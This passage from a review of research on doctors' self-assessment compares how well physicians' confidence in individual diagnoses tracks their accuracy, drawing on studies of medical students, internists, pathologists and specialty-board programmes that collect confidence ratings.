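In a newer study, *Self-Monitoring Accuracy over Time for a Complex Diagnostic Skill*, 141 medical students completed six stations of a practical examination twice, six months apart. Their median score fell from 36.0 to 34.3 out of 50, and their median confidence fell from 3 to 2.8 out of 5. As a group they seem to have noticed the decline in their skills, but the fall in confidence was small and individual patterns varied. The researchers conclude that self-monitoring accuracy changes over time and is not a stable trait, which fits the low correlations between measures in the licensing examination.

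### Comparing people and comparing answers

The claim that self-monitoring is much more accurate than global self-assessment is based on comparing a between-person correlation with a within-person difference. A correlation of 0.2 and a highly significant difference do not show which judgement is more accurate, because significance also depends on the number of answers and candidates.

The earlier bet on which of two people performs better gives a rough way to compare global self-assessment with self-monitoring. For self-monitoring, the bet is on which of two answers by the same student, one right and one wrong, is the wrong one. The bettor chooses the answer that shows more signs of doubt, or tosses a coin if both show the same amount.

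| Sign used for the bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Global self-rating, medical students (*r* = 0.22) | 57% |
| Flag, licensing examination | 52% |
| Changed answer, licensing examination | 58% |
| Deferral, if Agrawal's students deferred a third of questions | 64% |
| Three levels of confidence, Berlin | about 71% |

The last figure combines the ratings of fifth-semester students with the overall accuracy at each level of confidence. All the figures for answers are approximations from published averages. By these estimates, explicit confidence ratings appear clearly better than global self-ratings, while flags appear no better than global self-ratings and perhaps worse. The advantage of self-monitoring depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and even the best of these measures is far below 100%.

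The comparison is not entirely fair, even on a common scale. Examination questions range from easy to obscure, whereas licensing candidates have all completed medical school and so differ less from one another. As the example of professional footballers in the previous section illustrates, things that differ greatly are easier to rank. A student could also do well at the second bet without any insight into her own knowledge, by doubting her answers to questions that most people would find hard.

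A stricter test would compare how well a student's doubts predict her own errors with how well they predict a classmate's. If they predicted both equally well, she would be judging the questions rather than herself. The Canadian data offer some indirect evidence. McConnell and her colleagues found the same patterns in questions whose difficulty the computer had matched to each candidate as in the other questions. Matching should reduce the variation in difficulty, so an awareness that some questions are hard for everyone is less likely to be the whole explanation, although matched questions still vary somewhat in difficulty.

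### Exam technique

Students learn to mark a multiple-choice question they cannot answer, move on, and return to it if there is time. McConnell and her co-authors acknowledge that other researchers have interpreted similar patterns as test-taking strategy, and that candidates with more knowledge apply such strategies more efficiently. This would explain why high scorers flagged more, even if they were no more cautious as clinicians.

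Returning to doubtful questions works only if the candidate can tell which ones are doubtful, so her doubts are real even if the objection is right. The objection is a reason to question whether she would do the same with patients. In an examination, she knows that each question has one correct answer and that many questions are meant to be difficult. In a clinic, most headaches are harmless, no list of options reminds her of a diagnosis she has forgotten, and she may have no reason to pause.

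The deferral experiments do more to make people pause, because the instructions ask them to judge every question. The results show that people can sort their answers when prompted, but not that they do so unprompted. The experiments also included few practising doctors. Participants in the general-knowledge studies were college students, according to Fraundorf and colleagues, and most participants in the later studies were medical students or licensing candidates. Moulton's study found that experienced surgeons slow down without prompting, but it could not count the times they failed to slow down when they should have, so each kind of research covers something the other leaves out.

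### Behaviour and stated doubt

Much of the evidence is about what people do, not what they say. People can spend longer on a question without being aware of a problem. They may take longer to reach a wrong answer simply because they know little about the subject. McConnell and her colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that candidates might be aware of a likely error "either consciously or unconsciously".

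A surgeon who slows down near a blood vessel helps the patient even if she couldn't have explained why she slowed down. But a resident who needs to call her supervisor must recognise her doubt and say so, because the supervisor can't act on it otherwise.

The objection applies less to deferral, which is a deliberate decision, and hardly at all to confidence ratings. Eva and Regehr collected such ratings in 2010, as did Agrawal and Kämmer, and in each case participants were more confident in their right answers. In the Berlin data, stated confidence also distinguished right from wrong answers better than behaviour did. Response time and answer changing were almost uncorrelated within individual students (median correlation −0.004), so combining them might reveal doubts that either alone would miss.

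People can therefore say, with some accuracy, whether they doubt a particular answer, but they are much worse at judging how accurate their doubts generally are. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, had 179 adults judge which of two boxes contained more dots and solve reasoning puzzles. All of them rated their confidence in each judgement about the dots, and 87 also rated their confidence in their puzzle answers. About four weeks later, they completed an eight-item questionnaire about their own monitoring, with statements such as "I tend to be accurate in my self-assessments."

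People who rated themselves highly on the questionnaire tended to have a lower *D* on the puzzles (*r* = −0.28). The correlation for the dots was not statistically significant (*r* = −0.14). Two measures designed to remove the effects of ability and general confidence also showed no relationship with the questionnaire. Higher questionnaire scores did predict higher average confidence on the dots (*r* = 0.30) and slightly worse performance on both tasks, so the questionnaire seems to have identified people who were confident rather than perceptive.

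It is safer to call the self-reports uninformative than to call them reliably false, as Double does. The negative correlations were mostly small, and those for the puzzles came from only 87 people. The questionnaire also concerned tasks in general, and participants may have been thinking of their jobs when they answered it. Double cites an earlier meta-analysis of 23 studies that found a weak positive correlation of 0.22 between questionnaires and measures taken during a task.

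*Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving* nevertheless reports another negative relationship. Students who commented more on their own understanding while solving problems reported less monitoring on a questionnaire. Struggling students may have commented more, and frequent monitoring is not necessarily accurate, but the questionnaire was a poor guide to what students did while solving the problems.

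In medicine, the finding applies to a doctor who says that she always knows when to ask for help. She is judging her self-monitoring overall, which is itself a global self-assessment. An employer should give her claim no more weight than her rating of her own diagnostic skill, even if doctors' self-monitoring is accurate.

### Global, topic and item level

When Eva and Regehr moved from total scores to single questions, they both asked for a narrower judgement and compared each person's answers with one another instead of comparing people. Studies of judgements about topics, which are broader than single questions but narrower than total scores, help to show that changing the comparison matters.

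In Tracey's study of New Zealand general practitioners, self-ratings on medical topics correlated only about 0.2 with test scores when the researchers compared doctors with one another. When Eva and Regehr let people choose subjects in 2007, each person put the subjects in a sensible order. The judgements were similar in scope, but the second study compared subjects within each person rather than comparing people. A doctor may therefore know that she is better at diabetes than at thyroid disease while having little idea whether she knows more about diabetes than other doctors do. The participants and tasks also differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

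Fraundorf and his co-authors propose testing self-assessment at three levels of specificity. Physicians would judge their overall competence, their knowledge of a topic such as hypertension, and their ability to answer a specific question about that topic. If certification bodies want to use doctors' confidence to choose what a test should cover, they need to know how specific the confidence ratings must be. Doctors could rate themselves on 20 topics in a few minutes, but to rate themselves on every item they would have to sit the test first.

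Such a study would be most informative if it used the same doctors and a percentage scale at every level, and made both kinds of comparison wherever possible. At item level, researchers could test whether each doctor was more often right on the questions they felt more confident about, and whether, on any one question, the more confident doctors were more often right. If item-level confidence predicted accuracy well in the first comparison but poorly in the second, much of the apparent superiority of self-monitoring would come from how researchers had calculated it.

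Fraundorf and colleagues also suggest adapting the two-round procedure for practising physicians. Researchers would also examine when doctors choose to consult an outside source and whether doing so makes their answers more accurate. The deferral experiments did not examine this. They show that people put off many of the questions they would get wrong, but a patient benefits only if the doctor then finds the right answer.

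## When confidence during diagnosis misleads

Most of the self-monitoring experiments used test questions, but in diagnosis an unnoticed error can keep a patient from getting the right treatment. Early evidence from skin disease was encouraging. In *The development of expertise in dermatology*, Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) showed 30 people 100 slides of 20 common skin disorders. Six people were at each of five levels, from preclinical medical student to dermatologist. Accuracy rose from 21% among medical students to 87% among dermatologists, and at every level people took longer over the slides they got wrong.

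Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, give times for three of the groups, apparently from the same experiment. Residents took an average of 9.0 seconds when they were right and 12.2 when they were wrong. Dermatologists took 7.7 seconds when right and 17.5 when wrong, so taking longer was the clearest sign of error in the most expert group.

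Despite this delay, the dermatologists rarely admitted uncertainty. They could answer "don't know" but did so for only 0.3% of the slides, while getting 14.5% wrong, or roughly one "don't know" for every 50 errors. The instruction to diagnose as fast as possible may have discouraged that answer. In a clinic, the delay would help a patient only if the doctor treated it as a reason to check the diagnosis.

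### Would doctors have asked for help?

Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, recruited 72 each of senior medical students, senior residents and faculty internists at three academic medical centres. Each participant read detailed summaries of nine difficult cases, drawn from a set of 36, and listed the possible diagnoses. A list counted as correct if it contained the true disease. The researchers measured confidence by asking participants how likely they would be to seek help with the diagnosis at that point.

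Confidence and correctness agree when a doctor is right and would not seek help, or is wrong and would. The researchers measured this agreement with kappa, which removes the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For all participants, kappa was 0.314. The last column of the table is illustrative and assumes that half of each group's lists were correct.

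| Group | Kappa | Mismatches due to overconfidence | Errors made with confidence, if half the lists were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.349 | 25% | 16% |
| Residents | 0.227 | 41% | 32% |
| Faculty | 0.285 | 36% | 26% |

On that assumption, chance agreement is 50% however often people are confident. The residents' kappa then means that confidence and correctness matched in about 61 of 100 cases. Of the 50 errors in those cases, 16 were made with confidence. If the residents had sought help whenever they were in doubt, they would have done so for about two-thirds of their errors. Different accuracy would change these figures, but they illustrate what a kappa of 0.2 or 0.3 means for patients.

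In every group, underconfidence was more common than overconfidence. The residents were more prone to overconfidence than the students, who presumably knew less. This does not fit a simple version of the unskilled-and-unaware pattern. The students may have realised that the cases were too difficult for them. Friedman and colleagues concluded that hospitals cannot rely only on clinicians' sense of when they need help, and the kappas support that modest claim.

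### Hard cases and steady confidence

In 2013, Meyer and colleagues published a study of 118 general internists from across the United States. Each internist diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two more difficult. Each case had four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and a definitive test. After each stage, the internists named one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive test, they also said what further help they wanted.

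| | Easier cases | More difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (0–10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

If we treat the confidence scale as a percentage, which is only roughly justified, the internists' accuracy fell by 49.5 points and their confidence by 8. Their overconfidence, the gap between the two, grew from 17 points to 58.

The internists' confidence fell by a statistically significant amount on the harder cases, but the drop was too small to be of much use. At these average ratings, a doctor who calls a colleague whenever her confidence drops below 5 wouldn't call about either kind of case, even though she gets about half of the easier cases right and almost none of the harder ones.

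More confident internists also asked for fewer additional tests. On the difficult cases, the internists asked for reference materials more often but, according to Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval*, did not ask for more second opinions or referrals, even though another doctor might have questioned the diagnosis.

Hardeep Singh, one of Meyer's co-authors, says in CRICO's *Bold and Wrong* that certainty on such hard cases should have been very low. That assumes the internists could tell that the cases were hard. Suppose 100 patients have the same symptoms, but 90 have a common disease and 10 have a rare one. A doctor who diagnoses the common disease in all of them, with 90% confidence, is perfectly calibrated. If a researcher writes test cases about only the 10 patients with the rare disease, the same doctor will be 90% confident and always wrong.

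Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making* that artificial cases may have exaggerated physicians' overconfidence in older studies. This limits what four vignettes can show about internists' calibration in ordinary practice. But it does not reduce the risk to the ten patients, and the internists were also overconfident on the easier cases.

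### Why a wrong diagnosis can feel right

Norman's 1989 study suggests how this happens. The researchers concluded that experts diagnose mainly by rapid pattern recognition, and that many errors come from confusing a new case with a similar earlier one. The 1988 report includes some evidence that earlier cases influence diagnosis. General practitioners rated how typical various slides were, then returned at least four weeks later to diagnose a mixture of old and new ones. They misdiagnosed 46% of the new typical slides, but 31% of the typical slides they had seen once before. For atypical slides, the figures were 60% and 48%.

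A doctor who sees a round, scaly rash may remember several patients with ringworm and think of that diagnosis within a second or two. She will be right about most such rashes. But if this patient has a form of eczema that looks much the same, she will remember the same patients just as quickly, so she will have the same grounds for confidence as when she is right. Eczema would have taken her longer to think of, but she has no reason to start looking for it.

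The skin experiments show that the speed of a diagnosis is usually a helpful cue to its accuracy, but some errors are fast. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, had medical students, residents and certified dermatologists diagnose 50 skin images by choosing from three options. The dermatologists were right on 80% of their fastest answers and only 50% of their slowest. Checking only the slow answers would have missed the one in five fastest answers that were wrong.

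Taking longer doesn't always lower a doctor's confidence, either. In the eye-tracking experiment *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (2024), residents diagnosed cases with a suggested diagnosis that was sometimes wrong. They spent longer on the cases with a wrong suggestion, but were no less confident in them. Their confidence was also practically the same whether their own final diagnosis was right or wrong.

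### Confidence and accuracy since 2020

Other recent studies have found that confidence does separate right diagnoses from wrong ones, though not sharply. Clayton, Eguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?*, analysed the work of 187 pathologists who each interpreted 48 skin biopsies and 115 who each interpreted 60 breast biopsies. A diagnosis counted as right if it matched the consensus of three expert pathologists. For each participant, the researchers calculated the area under the curve (AUC), a measure of resolution. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

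Helm and colleagues used a different measure of resolution, gamma. It compares every right answer with every wrong one from the same person and leaves out ties:

γ = (pairs with higher confidence in the right answer − pairs with higher confidence in the wrong one) / (all pairs without ties)

Adding 1 to gamma and dividing by 2 gives the share of untied pairs in which the right answer had the higher rating, which makes the two studies roughly comparable.

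| Participants | Published figure | Right answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists, skin | AUC 0.64 | 64% |
| Pathologists, breast | AUC 0.66 | 66% |
| Dermatologists | γ 0.35 | about 68% |
| Dermatology residents | γ 0.23 | about 62% |
| Medical students, skin images | γ 0.07 | about 54% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The Berlin students, answering multiple-choice questions, scored about 71% on a similar comparison, so specialists judging images from their own field did no better than students taking a test. The medical students in Helm's study did not do significantly better than chance. There were only 14 of them, and none had been formally taught dermatology.

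Averages hide large differences between individuals. The skin pathologists' AUCs ranged from 0.37 to 0.87, although chance accounts for some of that spread because each pathologist read 48 cases. Experience, specialist training and overall confidence in reading such biopsies did not predict who had good resolution, and resolution was almost unrelated to accuracy. A department therefore could not use seniority or error rates to identify the pathologists whose doubts tended to indicate errors.

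Clayton and her colleagues also asked participants whether they would want a second opinion on each case. Among skin pathologists with an AUC of 0.8, the odds of wanting one were 4.59 times as high for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one. Among those with an AUC of 0.5, the ratio was 1.18 and not statistically significant. If both groups wanted a second opinion on 30% of their right diagnoses, the first group would want one on about 66% of their wrong diagnoses, and the second on about 34%. The results for breast biopsies were similar.

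These requests were hypothetical, and someone who reports low confidence may say she wants a second opinion mainly to be consistent. Even so, the study connects resolution with an action that could correct the error. Helm and his co-authors examined the same connection by asking participants what they would do next. The correlation between confidence and the choice to act or do nothing was 0.53 for dermatologists, 0.24 for residents and 0.09 for students. In 12.1% of responses to the ten melanoma images, participants missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing.

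Willingness to seek help is not enough if physicians want help about as often when they are right as when they are wrong. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), internal medicine residents wanted to consult additional resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. They wanted to look something up for most of their errors mainly because they wanted to do so for most cases. They did notice some difference between the two groups, finding the cases they got wrong more complex (an effect size of 0.67) and more effortful (0.81).

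The most carefully designed recent study is a preprint by Lakhlifi and colleagues. They gave 52 French general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists 60 written cases of acute headache, and asked whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours. Half the cases contained at least one "red flag", a warning sign listed in official guidelines. The doctors decided correctly in 78.6% of cases and reported an average confidence of 87.5%. The median doctor was 4 percentage points more confident when right than when wrong.

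This overconfidence is much smaller than what Meyer found, but part of the same pattern appears. Median accuracy was 87.5% with two or more red flags and 57.7% with only one, yet confidence did not vary significantly with the number of red flags. The doctors were also slightly more confident when they wrongly sent an urgent case home (84.2%) than when they made the usually far less dangerous mistake of calling a harmless case urgent (81.7%).

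At the end, the doctors estimated how many of the 60 cases they had got right. Lakhlifi and her colleagues report that these estimates were on average 9.6 points too low, which would mean that the same people were overconfident about single cases and underconfident overall. But they also report a median estimate of 83.3% and a median accuracy of 78.3%, with three-quarters of the doctors estimating 83.3% or more, which implies overestimation. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the study is poor evidence about how well doctors judge their overall accuracy, though it is still good evidence about their confidence in individual cases.

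Two smaller results agree with the table. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* (2022), rheumatologists had the right disease among their top three in 42% of cases. They put their chance of being correct at 61% when their top three included the right disease and 55% when it did not. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), which concerns facial melanoma, high-confidence diagnoses were right 76% to 80% of the time across groups with very different experience. High confidence was about equally reliable in every group, but at least one in five of these diagnoses was wrong.

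### Does overconfidence cause errors?

Berner and Graber (2008) make the best-known case that confidence can mislead doctors during diagnosis, in *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine*. They accept that doctors make most diagnoses quickly and automatically, and that most of these are correct. But they argue that doctors in general underestimate how likely they are to be wrong, partly because of how people think and partly because of how medicine is organised, including the lack of feedback on errors.

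Overconfidence harms a patient in this way only if the doctor is surer than she should be, her confidence stops her from checking, and the check would have revealed the error. Meyer, Helm and Lakhlifi all provide evidence for the first condition. The evidence for the second is correlational. Meyer's more confident internists wanted fewer tests, and Clayton's pathologists with poor resolution were less selective in asking for second opinions. The third is largely an assumption, because nobody in Meyer's or Clayton's study received a second opinion.

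Correlations are also consistent with the "double curse", in which lack of knowledge causes both the error and the misplaced confidence. If that is the cause, making the doctor less confident would not by itself give her the right answer. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (2023) reports that physicians misdiagnosed 52 of 111 simulated cases after looking at only 48% of the available test findings. The main cause was inadequate knowledge in one case and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis before considering enough of the evidence) in another. Overconfidence could well explain errors from premature closure, but it is a poor explanation for errors from inadequate knowledge.

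Better evidence supports the narrower claim that a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis is less likely to correct it, whatever caused the error. Fraundorf and colleagues write cautiously that Berner and Graber's review links overconfidence to diagnostic errors.

### Calibration or resolution

If doctors' confidence misleads them, educators need to know which fault to correct. Zwaan and Hautz (2019), in *Bridging the gap between uncertainty, confidence and diagnostic accuracy*, call calibration "key". Fraundorf and his co-authors count Zwaan and Hautz among those who see overconfidence as the particular problem for physicians. Eva and Regehr's position implies that resolution matters more than calibration.

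Each side is right about a different kind of decision. A pathologist who has time to send five of today's 50 slides to a colleague only needs to pick the five she is most likely to have misread. That depends only on resolution, which is how well her confidence separates the slides she read correctly from those she misread, so it doesn't matter whether she is 95% or 60% confident in the others.

A doctor who has one patient in front of her cannot rank. She has to decide whether this diagnosis is safe enough to act on. If a check costs *C*, a missed error does harm *H*, and the check always finds the error, then checking is worthwhile when:

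*p* < 1 − *C*/*H*

Here *p* is the chance that the diagnosis is right. If the burden of checking is 40% as large as the harm of a missed error, the doctor should check whenever *p* is below 60%. Meyer's internists would not have checked at all, because their confidence averaged about 72% on the easier cases and 64% on the harder ones. Their diagnoses were correct only 55% and 6% of the time, so they should have checked both kinds of case. Calibration matters here because the doctor compares her confidence with a fixed threshold. It also matters when she tells a patient how likely a diagnosis is, or when a consultant interprets how sure a resident sounds on the telephone.

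Calibration is in one respect easier to repair, because a doctor who is always 20 points too confident can learn to subtract 20. No uniform correction could have solved the problem in Meyer's study, though, because the internists were almost as confident on the difficult cases as on the easier ones. If every internist had lowered every rating by 17 points, average confidence would have been about right on the easier cases, at 55%, but still 47% on the difficult ones, where accuracy was 6%. The study is therefore weaker evidence for those who stress calibration than it appears to be.

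The two faults may also occur together. In the French study, the more overconfident doctors were, the less their confidence distinguished right decisions from wrong ones (*r* = −0.45). The scale may explain part of this, since a doctor who rates nearly every decision close to 100% has little room to rate the right ones higher than the wrong ones.

A third possibility is to change the threshold for action rather than physicians' confidence. The French neurologists missed 4.3 of the 30 urgent headaches on average, and the general practitioners missed 10.6. The specialties did not differ significantly in how well they could tell urgent cases from harmless ones. The neurologists were readier to call a case urgent, so they also raised more false alarms, 6.8 each compared with 2.8 for the general practitioners. For a symptom that is occasionally fatal, a rule that lowers the threshold may protect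 patients whose doctors feel no doubt.

### Trying to improve doctors' judgement

There is disagreement about whether teaching doctors to be more careful would reduce errors caused by overconfidence. According to a University of Oxford page on overdiagnosis, doctors make fewer errors when they combine intuitive and analytical thinking. But Monteiro and Norman (2013), in *Diagnostic Reasoning*, report growing evidence that neither telling people to slow down and concentrate nor teaching them about cognitive biases affects error rates. Methods that help people apply relevant knowledge have had some success.

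This counts against the simplest version of Berner and Graber's case, but not against the narrower claim about correcting errors. A doctor can spend longer on a diagnosis and still not think of the right disease. She may do better if, when in doubt, she asks a colleague who knows the disease.

Feedback is a more specific remedy, because it tells doctors where their confidence was misplaced. In *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*, Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018) investigated whether feedback could make specialists and medical students better calibrated. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023) describes a randomised experiment in which 125 interns in the Netherlands diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis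 was right, and a third also learned why the correct diagnosis was correct.

The third group's results are the hardest to interpret because interns can learn radiology from explanations as well as how to judge themselves. Suppose interns start with 70% confidence and 50% accuracy. If feedback lowers their confidence to 50%, they have become better judges of themselves. Their calibration is equally perfect if feedback instead raises their accuracy to 70% and leaves their confidence unchanged, but they may have learned only to read X-rays. Patients would benefit more from the second result. A hospital that wanted interns to recognise their errors on unfamiliar X-rays would need evidence that their confidence had fallen more on wrong diagnoses than on right ones.

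## External checks in training and certification, 2006 to 2026

Interns in a feedback experiment learn within minutes whether they read an X-ray correctly, but practicing doctors may never find out. In 2006, Davis and his co-authors recommended that professional development rely more on outside assessment. Kevin Eva went further, advising teachers to stop treating self-assessment as a general skill and to create occasions on which people discover their limits. For example, a student who tries and fails to interpret an electrocardiogram can tell that she can't read one, even if she isn't good at introspection.

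Results from the Canadian licensing examination give this advice some support. How well candidates noticed their errors in one area of medicine only weakly predicted how well they noticed them in another. However, each area had few questions, so chance explains part of the weak correlation, and a general skill may still exist.

Other educators kept self-assessment but changed the method. In informed self-assessment, doctors use external data and feedback to judge their own performance. Sargeant, Armson and colleagues (2010) investigated how people do this in *The Processes and Dimensions of Informed Self-Assessment*. Eva was a co-author, so the two approaches are closer than they may sound.

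### What people use to judge themselves

In 2008, the researchers held 17 focus groups in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Belgium. The 134 participants were 53 students, 32 doctors in postgraduate training and 49 practising physicians. All belonged to programmes with some formal self-assessment, such as keeping a portfolio or auditing patient records. They had also volunteered for the study, so they probably thought about their performance more than most doctors.

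Students and trainees particularly valued feedback from supervisors and senior colleagues, but sometimes received none, or none that was useful. Practising physicians reported few sources of direct feedback. They compared their methods with those of colleagues, and some relied on very broad signs of success. One physician reasoned that the care must be good because patients had stayed for 25 years. This is a poor external measure, since patients may also stay because the doctor is friendly or the office is nearby.

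Feelings were another source of information. A family physician described being telephoned at night about a delivery, not knowing what to do and feeling afraid. The physician then gave up deliveries. Self-monitoring during a single emergency had led to a global self-assessment and then to a change in practice. Eva wanted to create similar occasions without involving a real patient. A simulation or a test question can reveal the same gap safely.

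### Why they accepted or dismissed feedback

Trainees trusted feedback from an interested supervisor who had watched them over time and could describe what they had done. They gave less weight to supervisors who had rarely observed them. Some supervisors asked trainees what to write on the form and then ticked the boxes. Others contradicted one another about the right way to do a procedure.

Practising physicians sometimes blamed bad results on circumstances beyond their control. One who failed an insurance company's audit attributed this to having unusual patients, working alone and keeping paper records. These may be good reasons to question an audit, but a doctor who gives poor care could also cite them.

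Some people rejected bad news, but one trainee who received a below-standard score at first felt unfit to be a doctor, then accepted that the area was a weakness and needed work. Sargeant and her colleagues describe a process in which people find information, interpret it and respond to it, with their confidence, workplace and relationships influencing each step.

The physicians who most need feedback may also find it hardest to believe. Specialists whom colleagues rate lowest tend to overrate themselves, so their colleagues' feedback would contradict their self-assessments. Some participants in the focus groups ignored or rejected feedback that conflicted with how they saw themselves.

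*Tensions in informed self-assessment* (2011), based on the same focus groups, examines the conflict between wanting feedback and being reluctant to collect and use it. People who could give feedback may also be reluctant. One trainee pointed out that residents who criticise a friend must still work with that friend for another year, or even three.

The interviews explain why people trust a source of feedback, but they do not show whether those who accepted feedback became more accurate at assessing themselves. Testing that would require measuring their performance and self-ratings before and after the feedback.

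### Colleagues, charts and coaches

Several of the programmes in the study gave doctors evidence they rarely have in ordinary work. One was the Physician Achievement Review in Alberta, Canada, which used multisource feedback (ratings from several people who know a doctor's work). Each family physician also completed a self-assessment form, then received a report comparing her scores with the average profile of other family physicians. This gave her a standard for judging her work overall, which she would otherwise have to invent.

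Chart audits give physicians evidence about how they treat patients. An internist may remember ordering eye examinations for nearly all her patients with diabetes, for example, and discover from the charts that a third never had one. In a programme run by the American Board of Internal Medicine, internists audited their patients' records, examined how their practice was organised and, where appropriate, surveyed patients. They then tried an improvement and reflected on the result.

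Residents used the same programme in groups. Each resident contributed audits of five charts to a shared pool, and none received an individual assessment. A residency programme can learn from the pooled results where care is weak, but a resident who sees a poor group result can still assume that the others caused it.

A third programme, in Nova Scotia, brought family physicians together in small groups to discuss cases and evidence. In *Feedback data sources that inform physician self-assessment*, Lockyer, Armson and colleagues compared how physicians used these three kinds of programme to monitor themselves. *Features of assessment learners use to make informed self-assessments of clinical performance* covers students and trainees.

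Coaching is meant to help people who receive feedback but do not use it. Midwifery students in Ghent regularly reviewed their portfolios with an academic coach. In 2015, researchers published a model for such conversations with physicians. The coach first builds a relationship with the doctor and asks how they reacted to the results, then discusses the content of the results and plans a change. The researchers tested whether the model was feasible, not whether it improved care.

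### A few questions at a time

Specialty boards in the United States now give doctors much more frequent chances to discover their limits. The boards used to require an examination about every ten years, which did not always show doctors where they were weak. The American Board of Anesthesiology began piloting an alternative, MOCA Minute, in 2014, and it replaced the board's examination in 2016.

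The American Board of Anesthesiology currently gives doctors 120 multiple-choice questions a year, with one minute for each. They learn immediately whether they were right and can read an explanation with references. A progress report also includes 120 of the questions they most recently missed.

The board uses a statistical model of a doctor's answers to estimate the probability that her knowledge is up to date. She meets the standard if this probability is at least 10%. The low threshold protects competent doctors from failing by bad luck, but a doctor with an estimated 15% chance of being up to date also passes. The programme may therefore be more useful for showing doctors the gaps in their knowledge than for identifying those who should not be practising.

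The American Board of Anesthesiology (2026) asks doctors to rate their confidence and the question's relevance to their practice after each answer in MOCA Minute. The board has announced its first annual report on this feedback. The report is mainly about improving the test, and describes which questions the board has revised or removed.

Family physicians can use a separate programme, the Continuous Knowledge Self-Assessment, which offers 25 questions each quarter. Participants rate their confidence in each answer on a six-point scale before using the feedback and references (Wingrove, Bazemore and colleagues, 2025, *Knowledge Self-Assessment Engagement and Family Medicine Board Examination Outcomes*). They have no time limit and may consult outside sources.

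A confident error is especially informative because it reveals something the doctor didn't know and probably wouldn't have looked up. If she was "very confident" about the wrong drug, she learns from the explanation both which drug was right and that she needed to check. The ophthalmology board's Diplomate Digest (2019) argues that such detailed feedback helps physicians judge their knowledge more accurately.

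Boards also repeat questions. *LA-PM&R Performance*, from the American Board of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation (ABPMR), explains that a missed question returns in the next quarter, when the doctor can still earn full credit for it. It returns however confident she was in her answer. A question she guesses correctly does not return under this rule, although she may know no more about the subject than a colleague who guessed wrong. If boards used confidence ratings to schedule repeats, they could bring back questions that doctors guessed, whether or not the guess was correct.

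### What the confidence ratings reveal

The ratings provide evidence from large numbers of practising doctors, which most of the self-monitoring experiments lacked. Huaping Sun and colleagues analysed 5.8 million MOCA Minute responses from 25,404 anesthesiologists in 2018 and 2019. The last column of the table is illustrative and assumes that doctors used each rating for a third of their answers.

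| Confidence | Correct | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 53.6% | 49% |
| Somewhat confident | 67.9% | 34% |
| Very confident | 84.4% | 17% |

An equal split would give an overall score of 68.6%, close to the actual 68.3% on first-time questions, though other splits would also fit. If the split was equal, a doctor who looked up every answer she was unsure of would check a third of her answers and find about half of her errors. Agrawal's medical students would have caught about the same share of their errors by deferring a third of their questions.

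Anesthesiologists also spent longer on wrong answers (30.7 seconds) than on right ones (25.0 seconds). Practising specialists therefore show the same signs of doubt as students. But about one in six of their "very confident" answers was wrong, and they would not have caught those errors by relying on doubt. The confidence scale has no percentages, so it can't show whether they were overconfident. Because the responses come from many doctors, part of the difference in accuracy between the ratings may also reflect that more knowledgeable doctors are more confident.

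Wingrove and colleagues studied each family physician's ratings separately. They grouped the six points into high, medium and low confidence and calculated two scores:

*S* = % high confidence − % low confidence, on correct answers

*W* = % low confidence − % high confidence, on wrong answers

*S* measures how well a doctor recognises her strengths, and *W* how well she recognises her weaknesses. Neither is sufficient alone, since a doctor who is highly confident about everything has the best possible *S* and the worst possible *W*. If high, medium and low confidence count as 1, 0.5 and 0, the two scores combine into the measure of resolution used earlier:

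*D* = (*S* + *W*) / 2

For that overconfident doctor, *D* is zero. Physicians who scored in the bottom third on the later certification assessment had a lower *S* than those in the middle third, but a similar *W*. Greater caution alone would have lowered *S* and raised *W*, so the result suggests somewhat poorer resolution in the lowest-scoring group.

Physicians with a higher *S* or *W* did better on the certification assessment, even after the researchers accounted for earlier examination scores and other differences. Recognising gaps in their knowledge may have helped these doctors study. But the study cannot rule out that they had learned a lot since the earlier examination, which could be years old, and so were right with high confidence more often.

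Doctors who spent more time on low-confidence questions, and more time reading the explanations of their errors, later scored higher. The lowest-scoring third spent less time reviewing their errors than the middle third. This is again an association, but it fits the distinction between monitoring and control, since rating her confidence helps a doctor little unless she acts on her doubts.

Confidence also depends on the situation. Almanac's *Differences in Physician Performance and Self-rated Confidence* (2023) describes two family medicine assessments with questions of similar difficulty. Doctors were right more often on the higher-stakes assessment but were less confident. A board that used average confidence to estimate knowledge would have ranked the two sets of results in the wrong order. Groups of doctors may also use the confidence scale differently, which is why a pilot study summarised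 in Kinney's *Influence of Sex and Age on Ratings of Confidence and Relevance* examined the effects of sex and age.

### Widespread use and uncertain benefit

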